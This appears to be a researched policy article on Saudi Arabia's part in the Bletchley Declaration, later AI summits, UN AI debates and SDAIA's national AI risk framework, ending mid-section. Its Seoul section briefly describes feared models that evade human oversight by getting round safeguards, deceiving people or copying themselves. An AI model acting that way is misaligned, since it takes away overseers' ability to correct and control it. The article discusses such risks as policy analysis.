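# Saudi Arabia and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety

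## What Saudi Arabia agreed to at Bletchley Park

The Bletchley Declaration is a statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and on how governments should work together to manage them. Saudi Arabia, 27 other countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting that the British government held at Bletchley Park.

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the meeting. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) argued that leaders have to address the dangers of a new technology, however difficult that may be. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) identified two dangers for discussion: misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people want to keep in line with their values and intentions. It left bias, misinformation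 and mass automation mainly to other forums. Soliman (2023), in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute, also saw political motives in Sunak's coming election and London's wish to dilute the EU's influence over AI rules.

About 150 ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Alibaba and Tencent among the confirmed attendees. It lists the Saudi government but no Saudi company or university.

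### The Saudi delegation

Abdullah Alghamdi represented the kingdom. He holds the rank of minister and is president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the government body that sets AI policy. A royal decree created SDAIA in August 2019 and placed it directly under the prime minister, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is both prime minister and chairman of SDAIA's board, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

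*Saudi Arabian Official Participates in UK's AI Safety Summit* (Leaders MENA, 2023) reports that Alghamdi joined two discussions on the first day, one on unexpected leaps in what AI can do and the other on what scientists should do about AI's risks and opportunities. The chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarize both. In the first discussion, participants held that the promise of benefits was no reason to skip or rush safety testing. In the second, they held that the burden of proving a system safe should stay with its vendor. The notes do not attribute these views to anyone by name, so they show what Alghamdi heard but not what he argued.

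His own speech is better documented. According to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023), he called for collaboration and a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems). Most of the rest was about benefits and adaptation. He described a Saudi screening system for diabetic eye disease with up to 92% accuracy, work on detecting breast cancer, and a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills. The article reports no pledge to test models or regulate developers.

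He also held meetings on the sidelines of the summit. Arab News, in *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023), reported that he discussed the Declaration and cooperation between Britain and Saudi Arabia with Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI. He discussed AI ethics with Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and international controls on AI with Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister. He also met Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. The Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA president engages with global digital leaders at UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) also reports a meeting with Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary.

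The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, was absent from Bletchley but matters a good deal to the Declaration's later history. In May 2025 it launched Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models. In its annual report for 2025, PIF (2026) put its assets at more than $900 billion, up from $150 billion in 2015.

### Legal form

The Declaration is not a treaty, although its title alone does not show this. A document binds states only if they meant it to create legal rights and duties. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, but Britain and China used it in 1984 for a binding agreement on Hong Kong.

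The declaration's wording suggests that it is not binding. In the official text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments "affirm", "recognise", "note", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve". The text does not contain "shall", "agree" or "undertake", which US government guidance advises negotiators to keep out of non-binding documents. It also sets no deadlines, reporting duties or penalties, and creates no inspecting body. The closest it comes to a deadline is a statement that the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

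In *The Bletchley Declaration*, a legal commentary, O'Keeffe (2023) called the declaration voluntary and without real "legislative teeth". This probably helped it attract endorsers. K4DD (2025) observed in *Shaping the Future of AI* that non-binding AI agreements attract participants more easily because they have no built-in consequences for non-compliance. The United States, China, Israel and Saudi Arabia would have been unlikely to accept the same enforceable text within two days.

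Officials and reporters have used "signed" and "endorsed" for the same act. The UK government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia among the countries "endorsing" the Declaration, but also quotes Donelan on an agreement "signed by attendees". Sunak also said "signed", as did ministers in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The published document has no signatures, only a list headed "The countries represented were". This is normal because states do not generally sign and ratify declarations, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions*.

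New Zealand's case shows how informal joining the declaration is. The country had no representative at the summit, as RNZ reported in *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), so it was missing from the list. In October 2024 its technology minister announced that the country was joining, and the British government added a line to the web page. "Endorsed" is more exact than "signed", but the choice of word doesn't affect any country's obligations.

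Governments at the summit produced two further texts on 2 November, with different participants. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists Saudi Arabia among the countries that agreed to support an independent report on the science of frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Saudi Arabia, like China, India and the United Arab Emirates, is not among the participants in the plan for testing new models before and after release, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries and the EU took part in that plan, along with leading AI companies, and the governments said they would invest in public testing capability and share results where they safely could. Anything Saudi Arabia accepted about testing therefore comes from the Declaration, which is worded more loosely.

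### Shared beliefs

Much of the first half of the Declaration states what the governments believe. Its central term is frontier AI, which covers highly capable general-purpose models, and some narrow systems with harmful capabilities, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples.

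The word "today's" in the definition can be read two ways. If it means November 2023, any later model that matches the best models of that time will always count as frontier AI. If it means the time of reading, the threshold rises as the technology improves, and a model that would have led the field in 2023 can stop qualifying. The second reading fits the summit's papers better, because the UK government wrote of finding out where the frontier was and where it might move. It also favors a country whose developers trail the leaders, since fewer of their models would count as frontier AI.

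In the declaration, the governments accept that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems in keeping a system aligned with what people want. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation. They say they are concerned because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

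A government can act inconsistently with a belief it has stated, even if it has not broken a promise. For example, a country that accepted the possibility of catastrophe in 2023 and then wrote an AI policy that did not address misuse or loss of control would need to explain the omission.

The Bletchley Declaration covers much more than frontier AI. It mentions human rights three times, and the governments affirm "the necessity and urgency" of addressing issues that include privacy and data protection, fairness, accountability and human oversight. But the text names no particular right, no human rights treaty and no practice, such as surveillance, that a government should give up. Saudi Arabia therefore agreed that these issues matter, but did not accept a standard for judging its record on them.

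### Resolutions by governments

The governments come closest to making promises where they "resolve" to do something or set an agenda for themselves. Those passages do not use the word "commit", although the UK government later wrote that the Declaration had "committed countries" to collaborate on the science.

| What the governments said they would do | Wording that limits or loosens it |
|---|---|
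| Intensify and sustain cooperation to identify and understand frontier risks, and to act on them | They will act "as appropriate" |
| Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and sustain it as capabilities grow | No qualifier of substance |
| Build risk-based policies in their own countries | Policies are "respective"; collaboration is "as appropriate"; approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" |
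| Develop evaluation metrics, testing tools, public-sector capability and research | Metrics are to be "appropriate" and capability "relevant"; no amount of money or staff |
| Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | No named institution or minimum contribution |
| Keep up a global dialogue and meet again | No schedule after 2024 |

A hypothetical example shows how much room the qualifiers leave. Suppose a government publishes voluntary guidelines that ask developers to sort their AI systems by risk, but doesn't test any models, require anyone else to test them, or share anything with other governments. Without the qualifiers, the clause on risk-based policies would have governments build policies that ensure safety and collaborate on them. This government would do neither, because guidelines that developers may ignore ensure very little and it has not collaborated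 with anyone.

The declaration's qualifiers give Saudi Arabia an answer to both charges. It can reply that its approach merely differs, because its legal system favours guidance over statute at this stage, and that collaboration on testing was not "appropriate" for a country without a frontier developer. No outside body has the authority to overrule either claim. Almost the only government that plainly falls short of the declaration is one with no risk-based policy of any kind.

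Some of the commitments are looser than others. "As appropriate" applies to acting on frontier risks and collaborating on policy, but not to building scientific understanding, supporting the research network or sustaining cooperation. A country with weak AI law would therefore find it easier to defend its conduct under the text than one that stayed away from later summits or gave nothing to joint research.

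The governments also recognise that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises benefits and takes risks into account. A government with light rules can cite this passage in its defence. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments in the Declaration, but thought this was to be expected of a first declaration and a compromise among rivals. Soliman likewise judged that the text lacked specific policy goals and was modest compared with the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption.

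### Expectations of developers

In the remaining clauses, the governments state that organisations building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and name safety testing and evaluations as ways of meeting it. They also encourage "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. The companies at Bletchley did not endorse the Declaration, so these clauses express only what governments hoped developers would do.

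In Saudi Arabia the line between government and developer is less clear, because the state's fund launched Humain. If such a company reached the frontier, the state that endorsed the expectation could also ensure that the developer met it. The declaration's passage on responsibility covers all "actors developing frontier AI capabilities", including state companies, but its agenda for governments calls for greater transparency only from "private actors". A state-backed developer could argue that this call does not apply to it, though the argument would be weak given the wider wording on responsibility.

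### Questions the text raises for Saudi Arabia

Evidence can answer these:

- Has the kingdom kept taking part in the summits, and has it endorsed the texts that came out of them in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi?
- Has it supplied experts, money or research to the international study of frontier AI safety?
- Does it have a risk-based AI policy, and does that policy deal with misuse and loss of control?
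- Can any Saudi public body test an advanced model for dangerous capabilities?
- Has any Saudi developer reached the frontier, or does the state's spending on computing make that likely?
- Do Saudi developers, Humain above all, publish safety evaluations and their plans for handling harmful capabilities?

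## Which later AI declarations Saudi Arabia joined

The summit series that began at Bletchley continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Saudi Arabia sent a delegation to all three. It endorsed a text in Seoul and another in New Delhi, but its name is not on the statement from Paris.

| Summit | Dates | Head of the Saudi delegation | Text | Saudi Arabia listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
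| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Abdullah Alghamdi, president of SDAIA | Bletchley Declaration | Yes |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Abdullah Alghamdi | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | No |
| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Prince Faisal bin Farhan, foreign minister | Paris Statement | No |
| New Delhi | 19–20 February 2026 | Abdullah Alghamdi | New Delhi Declaration | Yes |

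Saudi Arabia kept the Bletchley commitment to sustain a global dialogue by attending the summits. The content of the declarations is more informative than its attendance, because they differ greatly in how much they cover frontier risk.

### Seoul: the leaders' text and the ministers' text

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, where governments adopted texts on two consecutive days. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), annexed to the declaration, covered joint scientific work. Possible steps included sharing information about what models can do and where they fail, building evaluations together and monitoring safety incidents. The leaders also wanted an international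 network to speed up AI safety science.

Neither text lists Saudi Arabia. At Bletchley, the same ten countries and the EU had joined the plan for testing new models, so Saudi Arabia was outside this group both times. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were also outside it, and neither text shows whether the hosts had invited any of the three.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia, and a representative of the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists only eleven signatories for Seoul, which is correct for the leaders' declaration but omits those of the ministerial statement.

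The ministers went further than the Bletchley Declaration in describing what a dangerous model could do. They recognised a severe risk in a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They saw another in a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, which it might do by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

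They also planned to identify thresholds at which risk would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce it. For example, testers might find that a model with its safeguards switched off can guide someone with ordinary scientific training through making a nerve agent. If an agreed threshold covered that capability, it would already be settled that the model needs effective safeguards, and the developer could no longer argue that the capability was too minor to matter. The ministers did not specify what a government should do if the developer released the model anyway.

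The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready before the Paris summit. This is the closest that any summit text endorsed by Saudi Arabia comes to setting a deadline for real work. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop such thresholds. The statement uses softer wording, saying that ministers "plan to collaborate" on thresholds and have an "ambition" of developing proposals.

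The passage on governments' duties at home probably matters most for Saudi Arabia. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised that it was their role to establish frameworks for managing the risks of developing, deploying and using frontier models in their own jurisdictions. Because deployment and use are included, a government has less excuse for inaction if it has no frontier developer, since its country can still use models built elsewhere.

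Other parts are more flexible. The ministers' role in promoting external evaluations covers only models that are developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on testing guidelines, through AI safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". A country with no safety institute can therefore still take part through a body such as SDAIA.

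Little of this reached the Saudi public. The Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) covered cooperation on safety tests, the need to manage significant risks, and help for start-ups and public services, but did not mention weapons, evasion of oversight or thresholds. Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024) reported that Alghamdi spoke mainly about open-source AI at a roundtable in Seoul, saying it gives more people access to advanced tools. He also called for strict data protection laws, common international standards and strong governance frameworks.

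Open release is directly relevant to severe risk because a developer cannot take back a model that others have downloaded. The article reports no comment from him on this. He may have raised it in closed sessions, but after the kingdom endorsed a detailed text on severe risks, its public statements were about other topics.

### The companies' commitments in Seoul

Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, which are voluntary and separate from the governments' texts. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework if it had not already done so. The framework would explain how the company measures the risks of its frontier models, when a severe risk becomes intolerable and how it will stay below that threshold. If a company could not keep the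 risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Companies were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit.

The first sixteen organisations to agree included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai, and two from the UAE, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none from Saudi Arabia. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic AI, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

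The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was last updated on 7 February 2025, three months before PIF launched Humain, so it cannot show whether Humain joined later. But in December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, still counted the original sixteen companies and four additions, and no Saudi company had joined by then.

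Not every company that joined has published a safety framework. METR found published frontier safety policies from twelve companies, including G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of such documents, lists the Technology Innovation Institute among six signatories that had yet to publish one. A Saudi developer could publish a framework without joining, which would serve the purpose of the Bletchley clause on transparency better than a signature alone.

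### Paris: present but not listed

The foreign minister led Saudi Arabia's delegation to Paris on behalf of the crown prince, and Alghamdi was a member, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025). Alghamdi spoke on 10 February at a session with President Emmanuel Macron of France and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) reports that he presented Saudi governance of AI as a pioneering model for the region and the world. As evidence, he cited 65 Saudi policies in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the United States and Britain had more. A high count doesn't show that the policies require much of anyone.

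He ended by calling for unified international efforts. The next day, the French president's office released the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The list of signatories released with it did not include Saudi Arabia.

That list looks hurried, since it includes Estonia twice, and Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the Élysée said more countries might sign. Another copy of the statement from the AI Action Summit (2025), on the Canadian prime minister's website, lists Estonia once and adds Cambodia, so it is probably the later version. Saudi Arabia is not among its 58 countries either, though the UAE is on both lists.

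Saudi officials do not appear to have explained why the country is not listed. The government may have objected to the text or may not have finished its approvals in time, so saying it refused would be a guess.

Britain and the United States, by contrast, made clear that they had chosen not to sign. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security, CSIS noted. The spokesperson also said Britain agreed with much of the text, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reported.

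Saudi Arabia may have had similar objections, since the statement mentions gender equality, human rights law and AI's energy use, any of which might have been awkward for an oil-exporting monarchy. However, the kingdom had already accepted references to human rights law and AI's environmental footprint in Seoul, and the UAE, another oil-exporting monarchy, signed in Paris. Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye also joined the ministers' text in Seoul but are missing from the Paris lists, so Saudi Arabia's absence was not especially unusual.

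Saudi Arabia missed very little on frontier risk by not joining the AI Action Summit statement. The statement does not mention frontier AI, biological weapons or loss of control, and it does not contain the proposals on thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by the summit. The signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and said they would keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. Most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, energy and a new platform for AI in the public interest.

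Critics noticed the change immediately. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. A government could have cared a great deal about AI safety and still declined to sign, although nothing suggests that such concern was Saudi Arabia's reason.

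### New Delhi: a broad and voluntary text

A year later Alghamdi led the delegation to New Delhi. Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Leads Saudi Delegation to India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gives the delegation's stated aims as highlighting projects under Vision 2030, the kingdom's economic reform plan, and strengthening ties with India. This time Saudi Arabia endorsed the declaration. It is number 70 on the AI Impact Summit's (2026) list of endorsers, which has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

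In a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", the declaration's endorsers call secure and robust AI foundational to building trust. They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries may adapt as they like.

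The passage does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, models that evade oversight or thresholds. The closest it comes is a remark that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. Governments did not promise to test anything or to ask developers to do so.

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, and the governments mostly "recognize" or "take note of" initiatives. They also promised to respect national sovereignty. China, Russia, Iran and Israel endorsed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had both declined to sign the Paris statement. A text that all of these governments can accept requires very little of any of them, so the Saudi endorsement is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. It does show that the kingdom is still taking part in the summit process. The next two summits will be in Geneva in 2027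 and the UAE in 2028, according to GCC Business News' *Saudi Arabia supports New Delhi AI Declaration; Drives Vision 2030*.

### Saudi statements at the United Nations

Saudi ministers and diplomats have spoken about AI at more length at the UN, and made their aims clearer there. Abdullah Alswaha, the minister of communications and information technology, said in a speech published by his ministry that the kingdom had recommended an independent international scientific committee on AI and a dialogue between governments on how to govern it. The UN has since created both. The kingdom worked through a UN advisory body with members from many countries, so it can claim to have supported these ideas early but not to have invented them.

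In June 2026 the Saudi ambassador to the UN, Abdulaziz Alwasil, addressed the co-chairs of that scientific panel at the General Assembly in New York on behalf of the Arab Group of states. VOI's *At the UN, Saudi Arabia Urges Global Governance of AI Use* reported that he welcomed the panel. According to Okaz, he said that member states should play the central role in any future arrangements for governing AI, and that each country has the right to shape its own policy according to its needs, priorities and stage of development. The risks he named were disinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks.

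Two of these risks, disinformation and cyberattacks, were also concerns at Bletchley. The report of the speech does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, both of which Saudi Arabia had recognised in Seoul as possible severe risks. The omission is weak evidence of Saudi Arabia's own position, because Alwasil was speaking for a group of governments, most of which never endorsed the Seoul text.

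The point about national policy matters more. It does not contradict the Seoul statement, in which ministers spoke of frameworks in their "respective jurisdictions". But a shared threshold is useful only if governments accept a limit they did not set alone. A state that insists on shaping its own policy can discuss thresholds and still decline to apply them.

The following month the UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It was the first meeting of all UN members specifically on governing AI, according to the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement on behalf of the EU. Alswaha led the Saudi delegation, which included Alghamdi, as the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology had announced in *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

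Alswaha complained that too few countries have frontier models. In a summary of the speech, the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026), he argues that the concentration of models and data centres in a few countries creates a shared duty not to leave the others behind, and that the world should recognise access to AI as a human right. The summary does not mention harm the models might cause. A year earlier, at an event for the UN's telecommunications agency, he had warned of an "existential gap", according to Arab News' *Saudi communications minister urges decisive action, global cooperation to address AI divide*. He meant unequal access to AI, whereas people who work on AI safety usually use "existential" for threats to human survival.

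The setting partly explains this, since the UN set up the forum in part to help close digital divides between countries, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Safety was also part of the Saudi programme. SDAIA helped to organise a session on "Responsible, Trusted, and Safe AI for Prosperity", where the Digital Cooperation Organization launched a guidebook for policymakers on ethical AI (*DCO, SDAIA and ICAIRE Convene High-Level Session*, 2026). In September 2026 the kingdom hosted UNESCO's global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). Alghamdi told the forum that countries should turn shared principles into action, according to Hassan (2026) in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*.

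### Support for safety, or attendance at any open forum?

One could read this record as steady support for AI safety. The best evidence is from the Seoul summit, where Saudi Arabia endorsed specific language on weapons and evasion of oversight. Joining was not automatic, since China attended the summit but is not on the ministers' list. Saudi Arabia also backed the UN's scientific panel, which gives governments a common source of evidence on AI.

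Saudi Arabia did not endorse the Paris Statement, which suggests that it does not simply sign whatever it is offered, as a more sceptical reader might say. It attended all four summits and the Geneva dialogue, but it passed over a statement that had almost no downside for it. The statement's main themes, wider access and help for developing countries, are the ones that Saudi ministers raise most often.

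The record better fits a third account, in which Saudi Arabia wants to take part in international discussions of AI and mostly uses them to argue for wider access, development and each state's freedom to set its own rules. It accepts language on severe risks when other governments draft it, but its representatives do not use that language in their reported speeches at these meetings. This judgement is based on public speeches and press summaries, which favour good news, and Saudi officials may speak more openly about risk in private.

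Saudi Arabia's record on these four declarations cannot settle the matter. Israel, the Philippines, Britain and the United States also endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and New Delhi texts but not the Paris one, and Britain and the United States had largely different reasons for not endorsing it. Better evidence would be work that costs money or gives up some control, such as testing models, sharing the results with other governments or proposing a threshold.

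## Safety research and AI rules in Saudi Arabia

SDAIA could do much of what governments promised at Bletchley within Saudi Arabia, by contributing to a shared science of AI risk, building the capacity to test models, and writing risk-based policy. It has done the most on policy. In 2026 it released a national framework for managing AI risks and consulted on a stricter policy that would let it block the release of dangerous systems. Its contribution to the science is smaller and harder to trace.

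### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. It does not recommend particular policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Governments take part by nominating someone to an advisory panel. Panel members comment on drafts, while Bengio and a separate team of researchers write the text and decide its final content. A government can therefore take part without contributing research, and nominating a panel member does not mean it accepts the conclusions.

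Fahad Albalawi of SDAIA sat on the advisory panel for the first edition of the International AI Safety Report. Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that SDAIA took part "for the second consecutive year", but names no Saudi author and no passage that SDAIA staff drafted. It does mention representatives from more than 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, which matches the make-up of the advisory panel, so Saudi Arabia was probably an adviser again in 2026.

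That is enough to meet the declaration's commitment to shared science, but it takes little effort. Citable Saudi research would contribute more. For example, safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages, and a Saudi laboratory would be well placed to measure how well they work in Arabic.

### Testing capability

Governments at Bletchley also said they would develop testing tools and expertise in the public sector. Britain, the United States and several others did so by creating AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, sometimes before release. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these bodies to develop common testing methods. Saudi Arabia was not a founding member and does not appear to have an AI safety institute. Kenya, which has no frontier AI developer, was a founding member, so having one was not a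 requirement for joining.

The Saudi body that comes closest to doing AI safety research is the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh, which works with UNESCO. It works on ethics and is not known for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) could do such testing, but it has mainly published guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Saudi Arabia could argue that it has kept its promise, because the Declaration's endorsers promised only "relevant" capability, but it has less to show for this promise than for any other in the Declaration.

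### From ethics principles to a risk framework

SDAIA began work on AI ethics principles in 2021 and issued them in 2022, according to its spokesman, Saeed Alshahrani, in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026). They had no legal force, and JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* described them as still in draft. SDAIA later produced a second version, under which the people who design, sell, buy, own or assess an AI system share responsibility for any harm it does, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*.

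The seven principles are:

- integrity and fairness
- privacy and security
- humanity, which includes respect for human rights and cultural values and leaving people in control of their choices
- social and environmental benefits
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and responsibility

The National AI Risk Management Framework builds on the same seven principles by giving organisations a procedure for deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to use. SDAIA first released a draft, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Saudi Arabia ICT*. The law firm Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates the final version to April 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the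 adoption date as 14 July 2026. SDAIA may have finished the document in April and launched it in July.

### How the framework works

The framework is for developers, operators and policymakers in both government and business. Gowling WLG divides its process into five steps, which an organisation repeats as its system changes:

1. Describe the system, including its purpose, its data, its permitted and forbidden uses, and how much it does without a person.
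2. Identify the risks. For each one, record whether it comes from a person or the system, whether anyone intends the harm, and whether it would appear before or after launch.
3. Assess each risk by scoring its likelihood and its impact from 1 to 4 and multiplying the two.
4. Treat the risk by avoiding it, reducing it, transferring part of it through a contract or insurance, or accepting it. Then score what remains, and decide whether to approve, restrict or stop the system.
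5. Monitor errors, performance and incidents, and reopen the assessment when the model, the data or the rules change.

Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Introduces National Framework for Managing AI Risks* gives four steps because it combines identification with assessment. The scores work out as follows:

| Chance of the harm in a year | Low impact (1) | Medium impact (2) | High impact (3) | Catastrophic impact (4) |
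|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: under 1% (1) | 1, low | 2, low | 3, medium | 4, medium |
| Unlikely: 1–10% (2) | 2, low | 4, medium | 6, medium | 8, high |
| Likely: 10–50% (3) | 3, medium | 6, medium | 9, high | 12, high |
| Near-certain: 50% or more (4) | 4, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 16, catastrophic |

This method handles rare disasters badly. A catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year scores 4, the same as an almost certain minor nuisance. Even a 40% chance of catastrophe scores only 12, which is "high", because the top rating requires a likelihood of at least 50%. The impact scale is also coarse at the top. Threats to public safety, such as an epidemic, and large leaks of sensitive data can both score 4 for impact.

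In SDAIA's worked example, a government agency uses a language model to help staff write memos, meeting summaries and first drafts of reports. A person reviews everything the model produces, the system runs on internal or approved government infrastructure, and staff may enter only non-sensitive information. SDAIA identifies eight risks and rates them all medium. A model with a 0.5% yearly chance of helping someone start an epidemic would also be rated medium.

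Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, so one could still refuse to accept the epidemic risk, although the score would not prompt it to do so.

### Coverage of frontier risks

The framework applies to large language models and other general-purpose systems, and SDAIA acknowledges that large models can develop unexpected abilities. Gowling WLG lists seven categories of risk:

- bias, discrimination and harm
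- privacy and security
- misinformation
- harmful use
- human–machine interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental effects
- safety and limitations

Loss of human control is in the category on human–machine interaction, next to over-reliance and excessive trust, which suggests that SDAIA mainly has in mind people who hand too much over to a machine. The ministers in Seoul were worried instead about a model that deceives people or gets round its safeguards. The category on safety and limitations is closer to that concern, because it includes systems that act in ways nobody intended and risks from several systems working together.

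Biological misuse is a clearer gap. The examples of harmful use in Gowling WLG's account are disinformation, spying, fraud and cyberattacks, and do not include biological or chemical weapons. An organisation could record a weapons risk under harmful use, but only if it thought of the risk on its own.

Okaz lists seven different risk types, and loss of control is not among them. Its list closely follows the seven principles, so the newspaper may have confused the risks with the principles. Gowling WLG's version is more detailed and probably more reliable.

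The framework is mostly about risks in using AI and sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. SDAIA's senior adviser on AI governance, Abdulrahman Alhabib, similarly argued in Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that humans are more dangerous than AI because they build it and decide how to use it. That view is a reasonable starting point for preventing misuse, but it helps little with a model that behaves in ways its developers did not choose.

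SDAIA's National AI Risk Management Framework is not binding. Akhbaar24's *"سدايا" تطلق الإطار الوطني لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* calls it an advisory reference. SDAIA presented it as a "guiding methodology" to specialists from 45 public and private bodies, according to Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Showcases National AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Gowling WLG still expects the framework's ideas about accountability to influence enforcement and liability.

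### A stricter policy in draft

Saudi Arabia has no law specifically on AI, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The government consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, but the draft is about "data embassies", which would let foreign organisations keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws. The National Cybersecurity Authority also consulted on AI security guidelines until August 2026.

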